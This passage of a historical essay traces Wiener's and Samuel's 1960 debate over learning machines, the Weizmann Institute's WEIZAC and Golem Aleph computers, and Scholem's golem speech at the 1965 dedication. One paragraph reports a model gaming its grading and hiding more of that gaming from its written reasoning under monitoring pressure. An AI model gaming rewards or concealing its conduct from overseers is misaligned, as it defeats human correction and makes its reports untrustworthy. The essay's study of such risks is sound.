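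The critic is a better answer to literal-mindedness than the handle or the failsafe, because an expert critic can recognize a bad result without having defined it beforehand. This works well for translation, where an expert can reject a sentence before anyone acts on it, but badly for nuclear war, which by Wiener's own account has no experts and where a wrong move may be irreversible. Wiener ended the chapter on critics by reminding readers that nuclear war has no experts, but he did not offer another safeguard.

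That leaves the careful choice of goals. Wiener wrote that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to, and that the designer has to foresee every step of the process. Nobody can do this for a learning machine because, as Wiener himself had argued, it can develop habits its designer did not foresee. As an engineering rule, this requirement would rule out learning machines. It makes more sense as a reason not to hand over a whole task at once, since people who work in stages can deal with new difficulties as they arise.

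Wiener also thought that progress in engineering made vague goals more dangerous. In the past, people could get away with an inadequate idea of what they wanted because their tools were too weak to carry it very far. With better machines, they would have to think harder about their purposes. When *U.S. News & World Report* asked him in 1964 whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely that danger if people did not take a realistic attitude. He called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

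### Wiener's article in *Science*

Most of these ideas had already appeared in Wiener's article of 6 May 1960, which he adapted from a lecture to a scientific meeting in Chicago the previous December. Wiener began by attacking the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought that many people drew from this the comforting conclusion that a machine always remains subject to its makers, who can step in at any time, and so dismissed the warnings of Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines taking control of mankind.

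Wiener replied that a machine can go beyond some of its designer's limits, which may make it dangerous as well as effective. His example was the checkers program, which could beat the man who had written it. In Wiener's view, the program was no longer fully under that man's control.

Wiener's argument about speed applies even to machines that are neither original nor very intelligent. He granted that, in principle, people may eventually be able to understand the behavior of any machine they can build. But this might take years or generations, and the machine might finish its task long before then, so even correct criticism would come too late to be useful. Wiener wrote that to ward off disaster, our understanding of our machines should develop in step with their performance. Automatic programming makes this harder because the designer no longer has in mind many of the stages by which the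 machine reaches its conclusions.

Another argument in the article fits less well with these. Wiener compared machines to slaves, whom their masters want to be both intelligent and subservient. He thought nobody could have both completely, and imagined a clever Greek philosopher dominating the less intelligent Roman who owned him. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw would come nearer. Wiener did not distinguish the danger of the philosopher, who has purposes of his own, from that of the broom, which follows its order too faithfully.

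### Samuel's answer

Arthur Samuel, whose program was Wiener's main evidence, replied in the same journal on 16 September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from an occasional malfunction, outputs nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

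Wiener and Samuel disagreed about originality, but much of the disagreement was about words. Wiener counted the program's new weights as something the machine had added, while Samuel could call them subsidiary results of his own rules. Both knew that Samuel had not chosen the final weights.

Samuel's denial that machines have a will is effective against the parts of Wiener's article that treat the machine as a rival. The jinni and the philosopher slave both have desires, and Wiener offered no evidence that a computer had any. If his case depended on these examples, Samuel's reply would have seriously weakened it.

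But the reply doesn't answer the argument from literal obedience, which depends on the same point Samuel asserts. The monkey's paw has no intentions, and the bottle factory has only the one its owner specified in advance. The harm comes from the gap between what he specified and what he wanted. Samuel knew of this gap from his own work. He had noted that a programmer who reversed the sign of the term for pieces would get a program that chose moves that lost them. The programmer would be unhappy with it even though it did only what people had put into it.

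A machine without a will can still be hard to stop. Even someone who wrote every instruction in a program may be unable to keep up with it as it runs. Samuel was defending a principle about where a machine's behavior comes from, whereas Wiener was asking whether people could correct that behavior in time, which matters more to the owner of the factory.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought that many perplexing problems should rightly be given to machines. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called a paper Wiener had written in 1952 level-headed, but blamed him for later developing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel thought events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified, and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see how much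 good the computer would do.

The paper Samuel preferred is closer to the later ones than he thought. In the lines he quoted, Wiener says that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will, which is also the point of the Monkey's Paw. Wiener mainly changed his estimate of what machines could do. In 1952 he had relied on their being much bulkier and simpler than the brain, and Samuel himself observed that startling gains in speed and complexity had since made this view out of date. Those gains may have made computers more useful, as Samuel said, but they also gave people less time to correct the machines.

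No learning machine had started a war by 1981, which supported Samuel's view, but few machines of that time learned their own way to a goal. Many now do, and some pursue a high score instead of what their designers intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its AI model Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which signs that a model was gaming its grading rose by 26 percent. The run put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and the share of gaming that the model did not mention there rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so a human critic who relied on that reasoning would have missed more of the gaming. Developers may be getting better at preventing this. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and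 Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

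## The Rehovot computer and how it was named Golem

Wiener wrote about machines in general, but Scholem spoke about a particular computer, the second that the Weizmann Institute had built for itself. The first was WEIZAC, short for Weizmann Automatic Computer.

### WEIZAC

Chaim Pekeris (1908–1993), a mathematician and geophysicist, came from Alytus in Lithuania and trained in the United States. According to National Academies Press' *Chaim Leib Pekeris*, antisemitic townspeople in Alytus murdered his parents and one of his sisters during the Holocaust. In 1948 he joined the institute in Rehovot to head its new department of applied mathematics. He wanted a computer there like the one John von Neumann was building at Princeton.

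Israel was rationing food and clothes at the time. Bogdanowicz (2006), in *Middle East's First Computer Named History Milestone*, names von Neumann, Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer among the advisers who debated the plan. Einstein objected that computers were experimental and very expensive, but the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Weizac Days* (1998) recounts that he eventually approved it.

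Gerald Estrin, an engineer from von Neumann's project, led the work. His wife Thelma, also an engineer, helped design the circuit that added numbers. Estrin recruited staff through newspaper advertisements and remembered the "bare shelves and dusty windows" of Tel Aviv's electronics shops. The team got precision parts from a workshop where Bulgarian immigrants made fans and bicycle parts. On 20 March 1955 the engineers connected the power, and a capacitor blew up in a shower of sparks. WEIZAC ran its first program that October, after the Estrins had gone home.

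Popular accounts put WEIZAC's cost at $50,000, a fifth of the institute's annual budget. *WEIZAC* (Corry and Leviathan 2019), a history based on the institute's archives, gives a total of about $350,000, more than a third of the budget for 1954. The higher figure is more believable, because Estrin expected the magnetic memory alone to cost at least $140,000.

WEIZAC computed for 46,151 hours, nearly two thirds of all the hours in its eight years of operation, before the institute switched it off at the end of 1963. Pekeris used it to calculate the energy of the helium atom to about ten significant figures. Other calculations dealt with the Earth's vibrations after earthquakes and with the tides. The tidal calculations revealed an area of the South Atlantic where the tide does not change.

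Pekeris shared some of Wiener's reluctance to put science at the service of the military. He strongly opposed any censorship of the institute's results and disliked letting Defense Ministry staff use WEIZAC. But the army did use the machine for intelligence work and weapons studies.

### Ben-Gurion's letter to Amos de Shalit

Israeli newspapers called WEIZAC an "electronic brain". David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, followed the project with interest but did not believe that a machine could have a mind like ours. On 13 January 1957 he wrote about this to Amos de Shalit, a nuclear physicist who had left the Ministry of Defense with a group of colleagues three years earlier to do pure research at the Weizmann Institute. The two men had talked at the apartment of Ben-Gurion's daughter Renana, and de Shalit's opinions about mind and consciousness had bothered Ben-Gurion ever since.

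The letter, which Corry and Leviathan quote at length, consists mostly of challenges. Ben-Gurion asked whether anyone could build two machines that would exchange letters like Spinoza's about art, philosophy and science. He asked whether a machine could travel around the world collecting facts and arrive at Darwin's theory, or write the Book of Job, Plato's *Symposium* or Einstein's theory of relativity. He granted that the most sophisticated machine "will perhaps be able to fulfill its builder's will". But he thought the human mind had almost no limits and that its processes, though connected to those of the body, were completely different in nature from mechanical ones.

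Ben-Gurion's examples do not establish that difference. Hardly anyone could have written the Book of Job or worked out relativity, so a machine could fail these tests and still think as well as most people. The exchange of letters is a fairer test, and it resembles Rabbi Zeira's test of Rava's man in the Talmud. Two computer programs can now exchange letters about philosophy, so Ben-Gurion's question no longer has the obvious answer he expected. Doing so would not prove that either program has a mind.

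Ben-Gurion treated carrying out the builder's will as the most a machine could achieve, and he saw no danger in it. Three years later, Wiener used the example of a bottle factory to point out the danger.

Corry and Leviathan also take the letter to mean that computers mattered mainly as an aid to atomic physics. That is hard to find in the lines they quote, where Ben-Gurion writes that the power of the human mind is his only reason for believing in atomic research. The mind continued to interest him, and in 1963 he told the psychologist Hans Kreitler that he could not stop thinking about "the mystery of human thought".

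### The design of the new computer

Pekeris and Zvi Riesel, who had become WEIZAC's chief engineer when Estrin left, began to consider a successor about two years after the machine went into service. According to *Mathematics at WIS After WEIZAC, Applied, and Pure* (2023), people at the institute had come to feel limited by WEIZAC's computing power. The machine later began to fail. Aviezri Fraenkel, one of its designers, recalls in the American Committee for the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Advancing Technology* that it was very reliable but that "slowly but surely its components started to break down". The National Library of Israel dates the first failures to 1959, too late for wear to have been the original reason for planning a replacement.

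The institute again started from an American design, this time ILLIAC II, which the University of Illinois put into operation in 1962. The chief engineer was Smil Ruhman, who had come to Rehovot on a Fulbright fellowship. WEIZAC had about 2,000 vacuum tubes, but Ruhman used printed circuits with a new type of switching transistor.

Brearley (1965), in *ILLIAC II*, describes three control units that worked simultaneously, so the computer's arithmetic unit spent less time waiting. The first directed the arithmetic, the second moved data between the main memory and slower storage, and the third fetched and stored the numbers for the calculation and partly decoded the instructions for the other two. The main memory held 8,192 words (groups of binary digits, or bits, that a computer handles as one unit), twice as many as WEIZAC's magnetic memory held when it was new. ILLIAC II could read a word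 in about two millionths of a second.

The Rehovot machine improved on this design mainly in precision. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Illinois computer was accurate to 13 decimal places and the new one to 19, at the same speed. The 13 places match ILLIAC II, which stored the digits of a number in 45 bits. That is enough for any 13-digit decimal number, since 2<sup>45</sup> is about 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. A 19-digit number needs 64 bits, because 2<sup>63</sup> is slightly less than 10<sup>19</sup>. ILLIAC II used another seven bits of each word for an exponent, which sets the position of the point. If Golem Aleph did the same and kept each number in a single word, its words were at least 71 bits long.

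The same arithmetic allows a comparison with WEIZAC and with the later Golem B:

| Computer | Main technology | Bits for the digits of a number | Full decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEIZAC | Vacuum tubes | 39, plus a sign | 11 |
| ILLIAC II | Transistors | 45 | 13 |
| Golem Aleph | Transistors on printed circuits | At least 64, calculated from its 19 digits | 19 |
| Golem B | Fast transistor circuits in several layers | 56 | 16 |

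### What the machine could and could not do

Extra digits matter in long calculations, because the computer rounds each result and the errors accumulate. Subtraction can make this much worse. If two numbers agree in their first ten digits, their difference has only three reliable digits on a 13-digit machine, but nine on a 19-digit machine. A programmer can get more digits on any computer by storing each number in two words, but the calculation then takes much longer.

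Predicting the tides is a calculation of this kind. The French mathematician Laplace worked out the basic theory in 1775, but the water at each point in the ocean affects the water around it, so a computer has to solve for a great many points together. JTA's *Weizmann scientists solve age old riddle of theory of tides* describes how the institute's scientists predicted the tides at every seaport in the world, reportedly the first calculation of world tides from theory alone.

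JTA put the new computer's construction cost at $800,000, more than twice what WEIZAC had cost. It added that the machine could plot tides and currents that were beyond an American computer the institute had bought the year before for $1,100,000. This is too strong as a general claim about tides, since even WEIZAC had calculated them for simplified oceans with coasts along lines of latitude and longitude, though more realistic oceans needed more computing. Even the new machine could not forecast the next day's weather, and Pekeris already wanted to build a "Super Golem" that could.

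The computer also served other departments. Corry and Leviathan describe how Ada Yonath used it to study the structure of the protein collagen, and how Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt used it to calculate the energies of molecules and the forces on them. In work like this, the computer calculated numerical results from equations the scientists supplied. All three scientists later won Nobel Prizes.

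Whether such a machine could learn depended on its program. Its circuits stayed the same from one job to the next, so running the tide equations a hundred times would not have made it better at solving them. But it was a general-purpose computer, like the IBM 704 that Samuel used, so with enough memory and a suitable program it could have been a learning machine in Wiener's sense. The golem of the legend needs no program because it understands spoken orders, which no computer of 1965 could do in any general way.

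### Scholem's suggestion and Pekeris's condition

When Scholem heard that the institute had finished its new computer, he suggested to Pekeris that it be named Golem Aleph. According to the National Library of Israel, Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why the machine should have that name.

Pekeris was a good person to approach with such an idea because he knew both Scholem and the novelist S. Y. Agnon, and he liked to mix scripture with computing. At a conference in 1964 he cited the prophet Micah's vision of peace, in which every man sits under his vine and fig tree, and added the hope that each man might "enjoy the brightness of his private electronic computer".

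### Sorting out the dates

Scholem spoke at the dedication on 17 June 1965, but accounts differ on when the computer was ready. The National Library of Israel says it was completed in 1963. That is probably too early, because late that year the Weizmann Institute of Science received an American computer, a CDC 1604, to use until its own was complete. The institute also says that the Estrins came back in 1963 to see WEIZAC retired, when its successor was still "about to be launched".

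Sources disagree on whether the Rehovot computer entered service in 1964 or 1965. Bogdanowicz writes that the new machine replaced WEIZAC in 1964, and the Weizmann Institute of Science gives the same year in its account of its computers. Corry and Leviathan write that the team activated it in 1965, although they print a photograph of it dated 1964. JTA's report that the institute "today put into use" a computer nicknamed the Golem also mentions the American computer bought "last year". If this was the CDC 1604, the report dates from 1964. The new machine therefore probably began work in 1964, though the institute may not have had it in full operation until 1965.

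National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM* reproduces a *Maariv* headline, dated 30 December 1963, and translates it as "Preparations in Rehovot for the Presentation of 'Golem B'". This complicates the story of the name, because the machine later known as Golem B did not exist at the time. Corry and Leviathan write that its design began only around the time Golem Aleph went into operation, ran into unexpected difficulties, and was complete by 1974. The computer became fully operational in 1976. The institute's date of 1972 is therefore too early for a finished machine, though it may mark some stage of construction.

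*The floating point unit of the Golem B computer* (Riesel, 1976) supports the later date and shows that Golem B was a new design. The computer loaded data into buffers before its arithmetic unit needed it. The unit multiplied by taking four bits of the multiplier at a time, so a 56-bit number took fourteen passes. Some accounts call Golem B a twin of Golem Aleph, but they may be confusing it with an identical copy of Golem Aleph that the institute built soon after the original. The copy cost far less because component prices had dropped.

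The *Maariv* headline most likely refers to Golem Aleph. The date fits, because at the end of December 1963 the institute was retiring WEIZAC and preparing to present its successor. The B stands for *bet*, the second Hebrew letter, and a journalist might have called the machine the second golem if he or she counted either Rabbi Loew's or WEIZAC as the first. If the library has dated the headline correctly, the computer was publicly known as a golem almost eighteen months before Scholem came to Rehovot to justify the name.

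## What Scholem said at the dedication

"Once upon a time there was a great rabbi in Prague," Scholem began on 17 June 1965, in the words that Lilla quotes. He told the Sabbath story of Rabbi Loew's golem and then compared this golem with the institute's new computer, feature by feature:

| Feature | Golem of Prague | Golem Aleph | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | 22 letters | Two digits | Likeness of structure |
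| Source of energy | The name of God | Electricity | Partly a likeness, partly a joke |
| Shape | Human | Not human | Contrast, told as a joke |
| Size | Grows in its rage | Expected to shrink | Contrast |
| Speech | None | None | Shared lack |
| Learning | Doubtful | Some | Contrast in the computer's favor |

### Letters, digits and energy

Scholem thought that the golem of legend and the computer rested on the same basic idea. The golem-maker combines Hebrew letters, as God does in the Book of Creation, while a computer combines 0 and 1 into strings that can express any letter or number. In a passage that the National Library of Israel quotes, Scholem called this progress and said that the old Kabbalists "would have been glad to learn of this simplification of their ...".

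The mathematics behind the joke is sound. Five binary digits have 32 possible arrangements, more than enough for 22 letters. If a programmer numbers the letters from 1 to 22 and writes the numbers in binary, *emet* ("truth"), the word that keeps some golems alive, becomes:

aleph, mem, tav = 00001 01101 10110

Without the first five digits, the string spells *met*, "death". Words are longer in the smaller alphabet, where three letters become fifteen digits.

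Order matters in both golem-making and programming. The Rhineland pietists had to recite their letters in the right sequence, and a program with two instructions swapped may give a wrong answer or none. But the pietists also expected to undo their work by reciting the letters backwards, while an engineer cannot undo a calculation by running the program's instructions in reverse order.

A larger difference is that the Kabbalists believed the letters could create things, because God had created with them. Binary digits have no such power. The same string can stand for a number, a letter or an instruction, depending on how the machine uses it, and calculating the tides on Golem Aleph did not affect them. In *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, a French essay that paraphrases much of the speech, Collet (2008) suggests that if nature is written in the language of mathematics, 0 and 1 are building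 blocks of the world as the letters are. But describing something mathematically does not create it. Scholem's comparison works better as a point about method, and he could have strengthened it by noting that the Book of Creation also counts numbers among its elements.

Scholem also said that both golems run on energy, one from the name of God and the other from electricity. In Collet's paraphrase, the name animates the golem because it is fully interpreted and spelled out, and a system of interpreted signs likewise makes the electric golem act. This describes the computer's program better than its power supply, because the current is the same for every job, while the program determines whether the machine predicts a tide or analyzes a protein. The slip of paper in the golem's mouth serves as both program and power supply, and removing it stops the golem just as cutting the current stops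 the computer.

### Shape, size and speech

Scholem admitted that the computer did not look like a man. "External beauty has been denied to him," he said, and he hoped to learn in due time what "spiritual beauties" were inside. Michael Rosen reports in the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* that Scholem described both the golem and the computer as made in the image of their creators. The computer's likeness to its makers cannot be one of appearance. It could be an operative image in Wiener's sense, but in 1965 it copied only a small part of what its makers could do, mainly arithmetic. Its lack of a human form suits the name Golem, which in the Bible means something unformed.

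The golem of Prague grows as it rages, whereas Scholem expected computers to get smaller as engineers improved them. He was right, but the contrast applies only to physical size. In Christoph Arnold's tale the golem is dangerous because of its bulk, while computers have become more powerful as they have shrunk. Pekeris's planned "Super Golem" was an example of this growth in power.

Scholem found both the golem and the computer sadly lacking in speech, which he took to be a sign of something more important, the spontaneity of intelligence. This was fair to the computer of 1965, which only produced results by running a program and never started a conversation, but a little unfair to the golem, which understood what the rabbi said. Rabbi Zeira had relied on the same connection between speech and mind when he recognized that the man Rava had made was artificial because he did not speak. Programs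 that converse have since weakened that connection, so anyone who denies that they have spontaneity needs evidence other than a lack of speech.

### Learning and memory

Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, but said the new golem, the computer, seemed able, "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself". He congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on doing better than the ancient ones.

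Scholem needed the words "in some ways" because the best-known work scientists did on Golem Aleph involved no learning. He was describing what computers in general could do more than what this one did.

Memory is part of the same contrast. Computers had memory by design, and Collet writes that von Neumann regarded it as the true seat of reasoning. A machine that learns has to keep something from its earlier attempts, as Samuel's checkers program did. In the legend, the golem has hardly any use for a memory. It goes back to its chores every week after the Sabbath, and no storyteller describes it getting better at them.

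Scholem treated learning as a reason for congratulation. For Wiener, it also explained how a maker can lose to his own machine.

### Human creation and God's

Scholem made two claims in the speech that he evidently meant seriously. One was that creating a golem is "an affirmation of the productive and creative power of Man", as the Washington Examiner quotes him, though he added that this power only reflects God's. In his story, the rabbi cannot bring the clay to life by concentration alone and also needs the name.

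On this view, an engineer who builds a computer is using a gift and need not be competing with the giver. Wiener had to deny that God is absolutely omnipotent to make the contest between creator and creature real, whereas Scholem did not have to limit God's power. The computer is no evidence for Scholem's condition, because transistors work equally well whether or not the engineer believes in God. Someone without religious belief can accept the first half of his claim without accepting the second.

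Scholem also used a medieval legend, which Collet retells, in which the makers' success hides the source of their power. The prophet Jeremiah is studying the Book of Creation when a voice from heaven tells him to choose a partner. He calls his son Sira, and they study together for three years. Then they combine the letters and create a man with the words "The Lord God is truth" on his face and a knife in his hand. The man uses the knife to scrape away the *aleph* of *emet* ("truth"), so that the words now mean "The Lord God is dead". Jeremiah tears his clothes at the blasphemy. The man explains that God made them in His image, but now that they have made a man too, people will say there is no god in the world except these two. Jeremiah and Sira then unmake him by writing the alphabet backwards.

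Collet places this story in the Book of Creation itself, but Jeremiah studies that book in the story, so the story is evidently a later legend about the book. Scholem considered it significant that the phrase "God is dead" first appears in a Kabbalistic text that warns against making a golem.

This golem can speak, is not out of control, understands the situation better than his makers do, and hurts nobody. The danger is that people will admire the makers so much that they forget God, and it would exist even if every golem were perfectly obedient. The letter that the golem scrapes away, *aleph*, is also in Scholem's name for the computer, where it serves as the Hebrew numeral one.

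In the legend, Jeremiah and his son destroy what they have made. Scholem cited its warning but did not ask Pekeris to destroy the Rehovot computer. Capeller (2017), in *The Golem Allegories*, calls Scholem's view of the Rehovot golem enthusiastic. That description fits his congratulations but not his use of the legend.

### A creature that may outgrow control

Scholem's other serious claim was that the golem, though controlled by its creator, "may have a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control".

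The Prague story supports this only in part, because the golem runs loose only after the rabbi makes a mistake. But the ghetto's safety depended on the rabbi alone, and he was in the synagogue when the trouble started. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the golem of the later legends had no will of its own and obeyed only the rabbi. No outside force could kill it, and it turned back to dust only when he revoked the charm.

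Golem Aleph was much easier to stop than the golem of legend, since anyone who could reach the power supply could turn it off. It had no limbs and affected the world only through people who used its results. A wrong tide table, for example, might put a ship aground. Scholem's warning makes more sense as a forecast about such machines than as a description of this one.

Wiener feared a machine that does exactly what it is told, while Scholem feared one that its maker can no longer control. Collet conflates these fears when she writes that Rabbi Loew gave apparently unambiguous orders, which the golem, having no free will, could not adapt to new situations. In the Sabbath story, the trouble comes from the rabbi leaving the golem active, not from any order he gave.

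### The scholar's golem

Scholem knew that the runaway golem was a late addition to the tradition. According to Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism who also wrote a study of the golem, Scholem had been interested in the subject since 1933. "The Idea of the Golem" began as a German lecture, which Idel dates to 1955, at a meeting of Eranos, a circle of scholars of religion and psychology. About twenty years later, Scholem's student Yosef Ben-Shlomo prepared a Hebrew version under his supervision, with many more sources.

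In that essay, the medieval mystic shapes the golem to enter an ecstatic contemplation of God's creative power, not to have a servant. In a sentence that the Jewish Review of Books quotes, the golem, "no sooner created, is dissolved again into dust", because it has served its purpose, "which is purely psychic".

In an *Encyclopaedia Judaica* entry that Idel quotes, Scholem distinguished the golem from Greek and Arab attempts to animate images by drawing down the power of the stars. He traced the Jewish idea to a magical reading of the Book of Creation and to the belief that letters have creative power. At Rehovot, his comparison of letters and digits thus came from his research, though the story he told did not.

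In his scholarly work, Scholem located the danger in several places. The essay places the danger of the medieval rite in the maker himself, whom a mistake in the procedure could destroy, and not in a golem with powers of its own. Scholem explained the dangerous golem of later legend by what he called telluric forces, the forces of the raw earth in its body. He found traces of an ancient belief that the earth has its own spirit, which could explain why a clay figure would start to grow by itself. Idel points out that Scholem did not show in detail how this belief reached medieval Jewish authors. Scholem thought that the dangerous golem might date only from the seventeenth century, although he saw it implied earlier in the work of the sixteenth-century Kabbalist Moses Cordovero.

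Neither explanation of the golem's danger applies well to a computer. Golem Aleph contained no spirit of the earth, and programming mistakes are not usually fatal to the programmer. At Rehovot, Scholem kept the idea of danger but dropped both of the old explanations for it.

### Idel's disagreement

Idel calls Scholem's last writings on the golem a masterpiece of erudition, but he disagrees with them on several points, including their use of the word "rite". In Judaism, a ritual is ordinarily something that religious law requires or at least encourages, and no one was required to make a golem. Idel therefore prefers "technique", which is also more neutral about the religious value of the practice.

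Scholem usually dated the instructions for making a golem no earlier than the writings of Eleazar of Worms, one of the Rhineland pietists, in the early thirteenth century. But when he discussed a comment on the Talmud by Rashi, who died more than a century earlier, he wrote that the idea of creating a man using the holy name was also known in general rabbinic tradition. Idel could not reconcile these statements and concluded that Scholem had wavered.

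Scholem and Idel also differ in emphasis about what the golem's makers wanted. Idel reads Scholem as saying that the mystic modeled a body out of dust and then experienced its coming to life only inwardly. But Idel notes that one of Scholem's formulations, which mentions breathing life into the golem, allows a more literal and magical reading. The medieval sages Idel describes wanted a creature that reflected God's creation, and took success as proof that they had reached spiritual perfection. He thinks it is modern people, alienated from God, who fear the theological implications of their own creative powers.

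Idel suspected that the setting of the Eranos lecture had narrowed Scholem's view. The audience could not have followed a close analysis of Hebrew texts, so Scholem concentrated on the general concept. Idel went back to the manuscripts and added authors whom earlier research on the golem had passed over, such as Isaac of Acre and nineteenth-century Hasidic writers.

If Idel is right, the medieval golem-makers were a little closer to the engineers at Rehovot than Scholem suggests in his essay, because they wanted something to happen outside their own minds. But The New Atlantis (2013), in its survey of the sources Idel collected, finds trouble with controlling a golem only from the early modern period onward, and very rarely even then, which is consistent with Scholem's late dating of the danger.

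### Why Scholem told the Prague story

Scholem needed a golem that has a maker and a job and can go wrong, for both his jokes and his warning, and the golem of Prague fit. Most of his listeners probably knew the story. The medieval rite would have been an odd comparison for a computer that the institute expected to work for years.

Scholem, who had helped to expose Rosenberg's book as a forgery, did not present the tale as history. The words "once upon a time" signal this fairly clearly, and in the National Library of Israel's account, popular tradition credits Rabbi Loew with the golem. In the library's and Collet's versions, the golem also protects the Jews of Prague from attack, the role that Rosenberg made famous. In Lilla's retelling, it simply serves the rabbi. The comparison with the computer works either way, because it depends on the golem's service and the loss of control over it.

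### "Don't destroy the world"

Scholem ended with a mock complaint. He said he had been urging the Weizmann Institute all his life to set up an "Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic", but it had never found the money. It had preferred "what they call Applied Mathematics and its sinister possibilities" to his own "more direct magical approach". He said the institute did not know what it was letting itself in for when it chose Pekeris over him. Resigned, he told the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world", and closed with "Shalom", which means both "peace" and "goodbye".

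Scholem's joke reverses the reputations that listeners would expect mathematics and demonology to have. He calls mathematics sinister and offers magic as the straightforward alternative. He also treats the two as rivals for the same budget, as if they did the same job. Wiener similarly associates a respectable institution with dangerous magic in his remark about inventors whose black spells suit a computer company.

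Scholem addresses the golem and its creator together. A computer of 1965 could not understand a request, so only the people who built and used it could act on his words. "Develop" still applies to both the golem and its creator, because the machine might improve through learning and Pekeris was already thinking about the next one. The National Library of Israel calls the ending a request to the inventors, which is right in practice but misses the joke of appealing to a machine's good sense.

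The singular "creator" follows the legend, in which Rabbi Loew works alone. It fits Pekeris less well, because he had wanted the computer but a team built it, with Smil Ruhman as chief engineer. The mock complaint also involves the institute, which chose applied mathematics and paid for it. Scholem did not say how these people should share the blame if something went wrong, but in his telling the institute "preferred" applied mathematics, and that choice gives it some responsibility for the result. He presented himself as a failed applicant for funding who could only make a request.

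The word "peacefully" in Scholem's plea had some force even without any mention of weapons, because computers had military uses and the Israeli army had used WEIZAC for weapons studies. Still, nobody at the ceremony can have thought that a machine for calculating tides was about to destroy the world. The plea also agrees with Scholem's earlier remark about control. If the golem can outgrow its creator's control, it makes sense to appeal to both of them.

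### Rabbi Loew's spiritual descendants

Scholem named John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, both dead by then, as the two people who had contributed most to "the magic that has produced the modern Golem". In Collet's account, Scholem called these two Jews spiritual descendants of Rabbi Loew. According to Collet, Theodore von Kármán, who advised the young von Neumann in Berlin, was proud to descend from Rabbi Loew by blood and regarded the rabbi as the first genius of applied mathematics.

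Von Neumann had a strong claim to Scholem's praise, especially in Rehovot, where WEIZAC was modeled on his Princeton machine. Wiener's claim is weaker because he was a theorist who did not build computers. Collet warns against treating the two as the computer's only creators and lists others, including Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace, Konrad Zuse, Alan Turing and Grace Hopper. Scholem's choice of these two also leaves out the engineers who built Golem Aleph, but it is understandable because he was tracing a line from Prague to Rehovot through famous Jewish mathematicians.

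Collet also writes that Wiener liked to pose as a spiritual descendant of Rabbi Loew, but she cites no source. This would have been surprising, since he had written about the golem with horror in *Cybernetics*. His relation to Jewish tradition was also complicated. His parents had hidden from him that the family was Jewish, and he found out at fifteen, when a teacher mentioned their supposed ancestor, the medieval philosopher Maimonides. The description of him as Rabbi Loew's heir more likely comes from Scholem.

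Scholem's praise shows that he knew of Wiener's reputation, but not that he had read *God and Golem, Inc.* He could have read it, since it had come out the year before. Idel describes the Rehovot speech as similar in spirit to Wiener's essay but does not say that Scholem borrowed from it.

The similarities are real but general. Both men mention the golem of Prague, call modern technology magic and say that machines can learn. Scholem had studied the golem for three decades and did not need Wiener as a source for it. Learning machines were also publicly known after Samuel's television demonstration. The most distinctive parts of Scholem's comparison, such as the letters and digits, the name and the electric current, and the growing and shrinking, have no counterpart in Wiener's book. If the *Maariv* headline dates from December 1963, people in Israel were also calling the computer a golem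 before Wiener's book was in print. Scholem may have read Wiener's book, but he could have written his speech without it.

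## Links between golem and machine before 1964

Readers often credit Wiener and Scholem as the first to tie the golem legend to machine obedience and the responsibility of makers. This combines four claims: that they were the first to compare the golem with an automaton, the first to compare it with a computer, the first to draw a lesson from it about obedient machines, and the first to draw one about the duties of the people who build them.

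The last two claims depend on whether someone not only told a story about a golem that runs wild but also applied it to real machines. Many writers told such stories before 1964, but very few applied them in this way.

### Obedience in the golem stories

Idel, in *Golems and God*, finds that nobody stressed the practical uses of a golem before the legends of the seventeenth century, so a lesson about obedient servants can hardly be older. Jakob Grimm printed one of these legends, the tale of the growing servant, in a journal of the German Romantics in 1808. In the version Ludewig (2022) recounts in *„grandiose Gebärde der Legende“*, the owner has let the golem grow too tall, so he orders it to pull off his boots to make it bend down. When it does, he rubs out the letter on its forehead, but the falling clay buries him.

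Grimm's golem never disobeys. The trick with the boots works only because the golem still follows orders, and its owner gets what he asked for, a golem within reach. The tale therefore resembles Wiener's warning about wishes, but Grimm presented it as a belief of Polish Jews and drew no lesson about machines.

Literal obedience is clearer in Rosenberg's 1909 book, where the rabbi's wife sends the golem for water and it floods the house because nobody tells it to stop. Ludewig treats the Sabbath story as a variation on Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which is more plausible than Schäfer's claim that the poem is a direct descendant of such misuse of the golem. Goethe wrote the poem in the 1790s, before the earliest known printed story about the Prague golem appeared in 1834.

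The German writer Arnold Zweig drew a lesson about obedience from the Sabbath story in *Die Schaubühne*, a theater weekly that kept that name until 1918. In the passage Ludewig quotes, Zweig argues that the golem's power comes from God, as the law of the Sabbath does, and that it breaks out in furious resistance when it is about to violate that law. On this reading, the golem defies an arrogant human being out of loyalty to a higher authority. Zweig was writing about divine law, not machinery, and his lesson is nearly the reverse of Wiener's, whose machines are dangerous because they have no higher standard than the order they received. Zweig also thought it a basic mistake to make the golem human, as recent books and films had done.

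### Makers in law, film and drama

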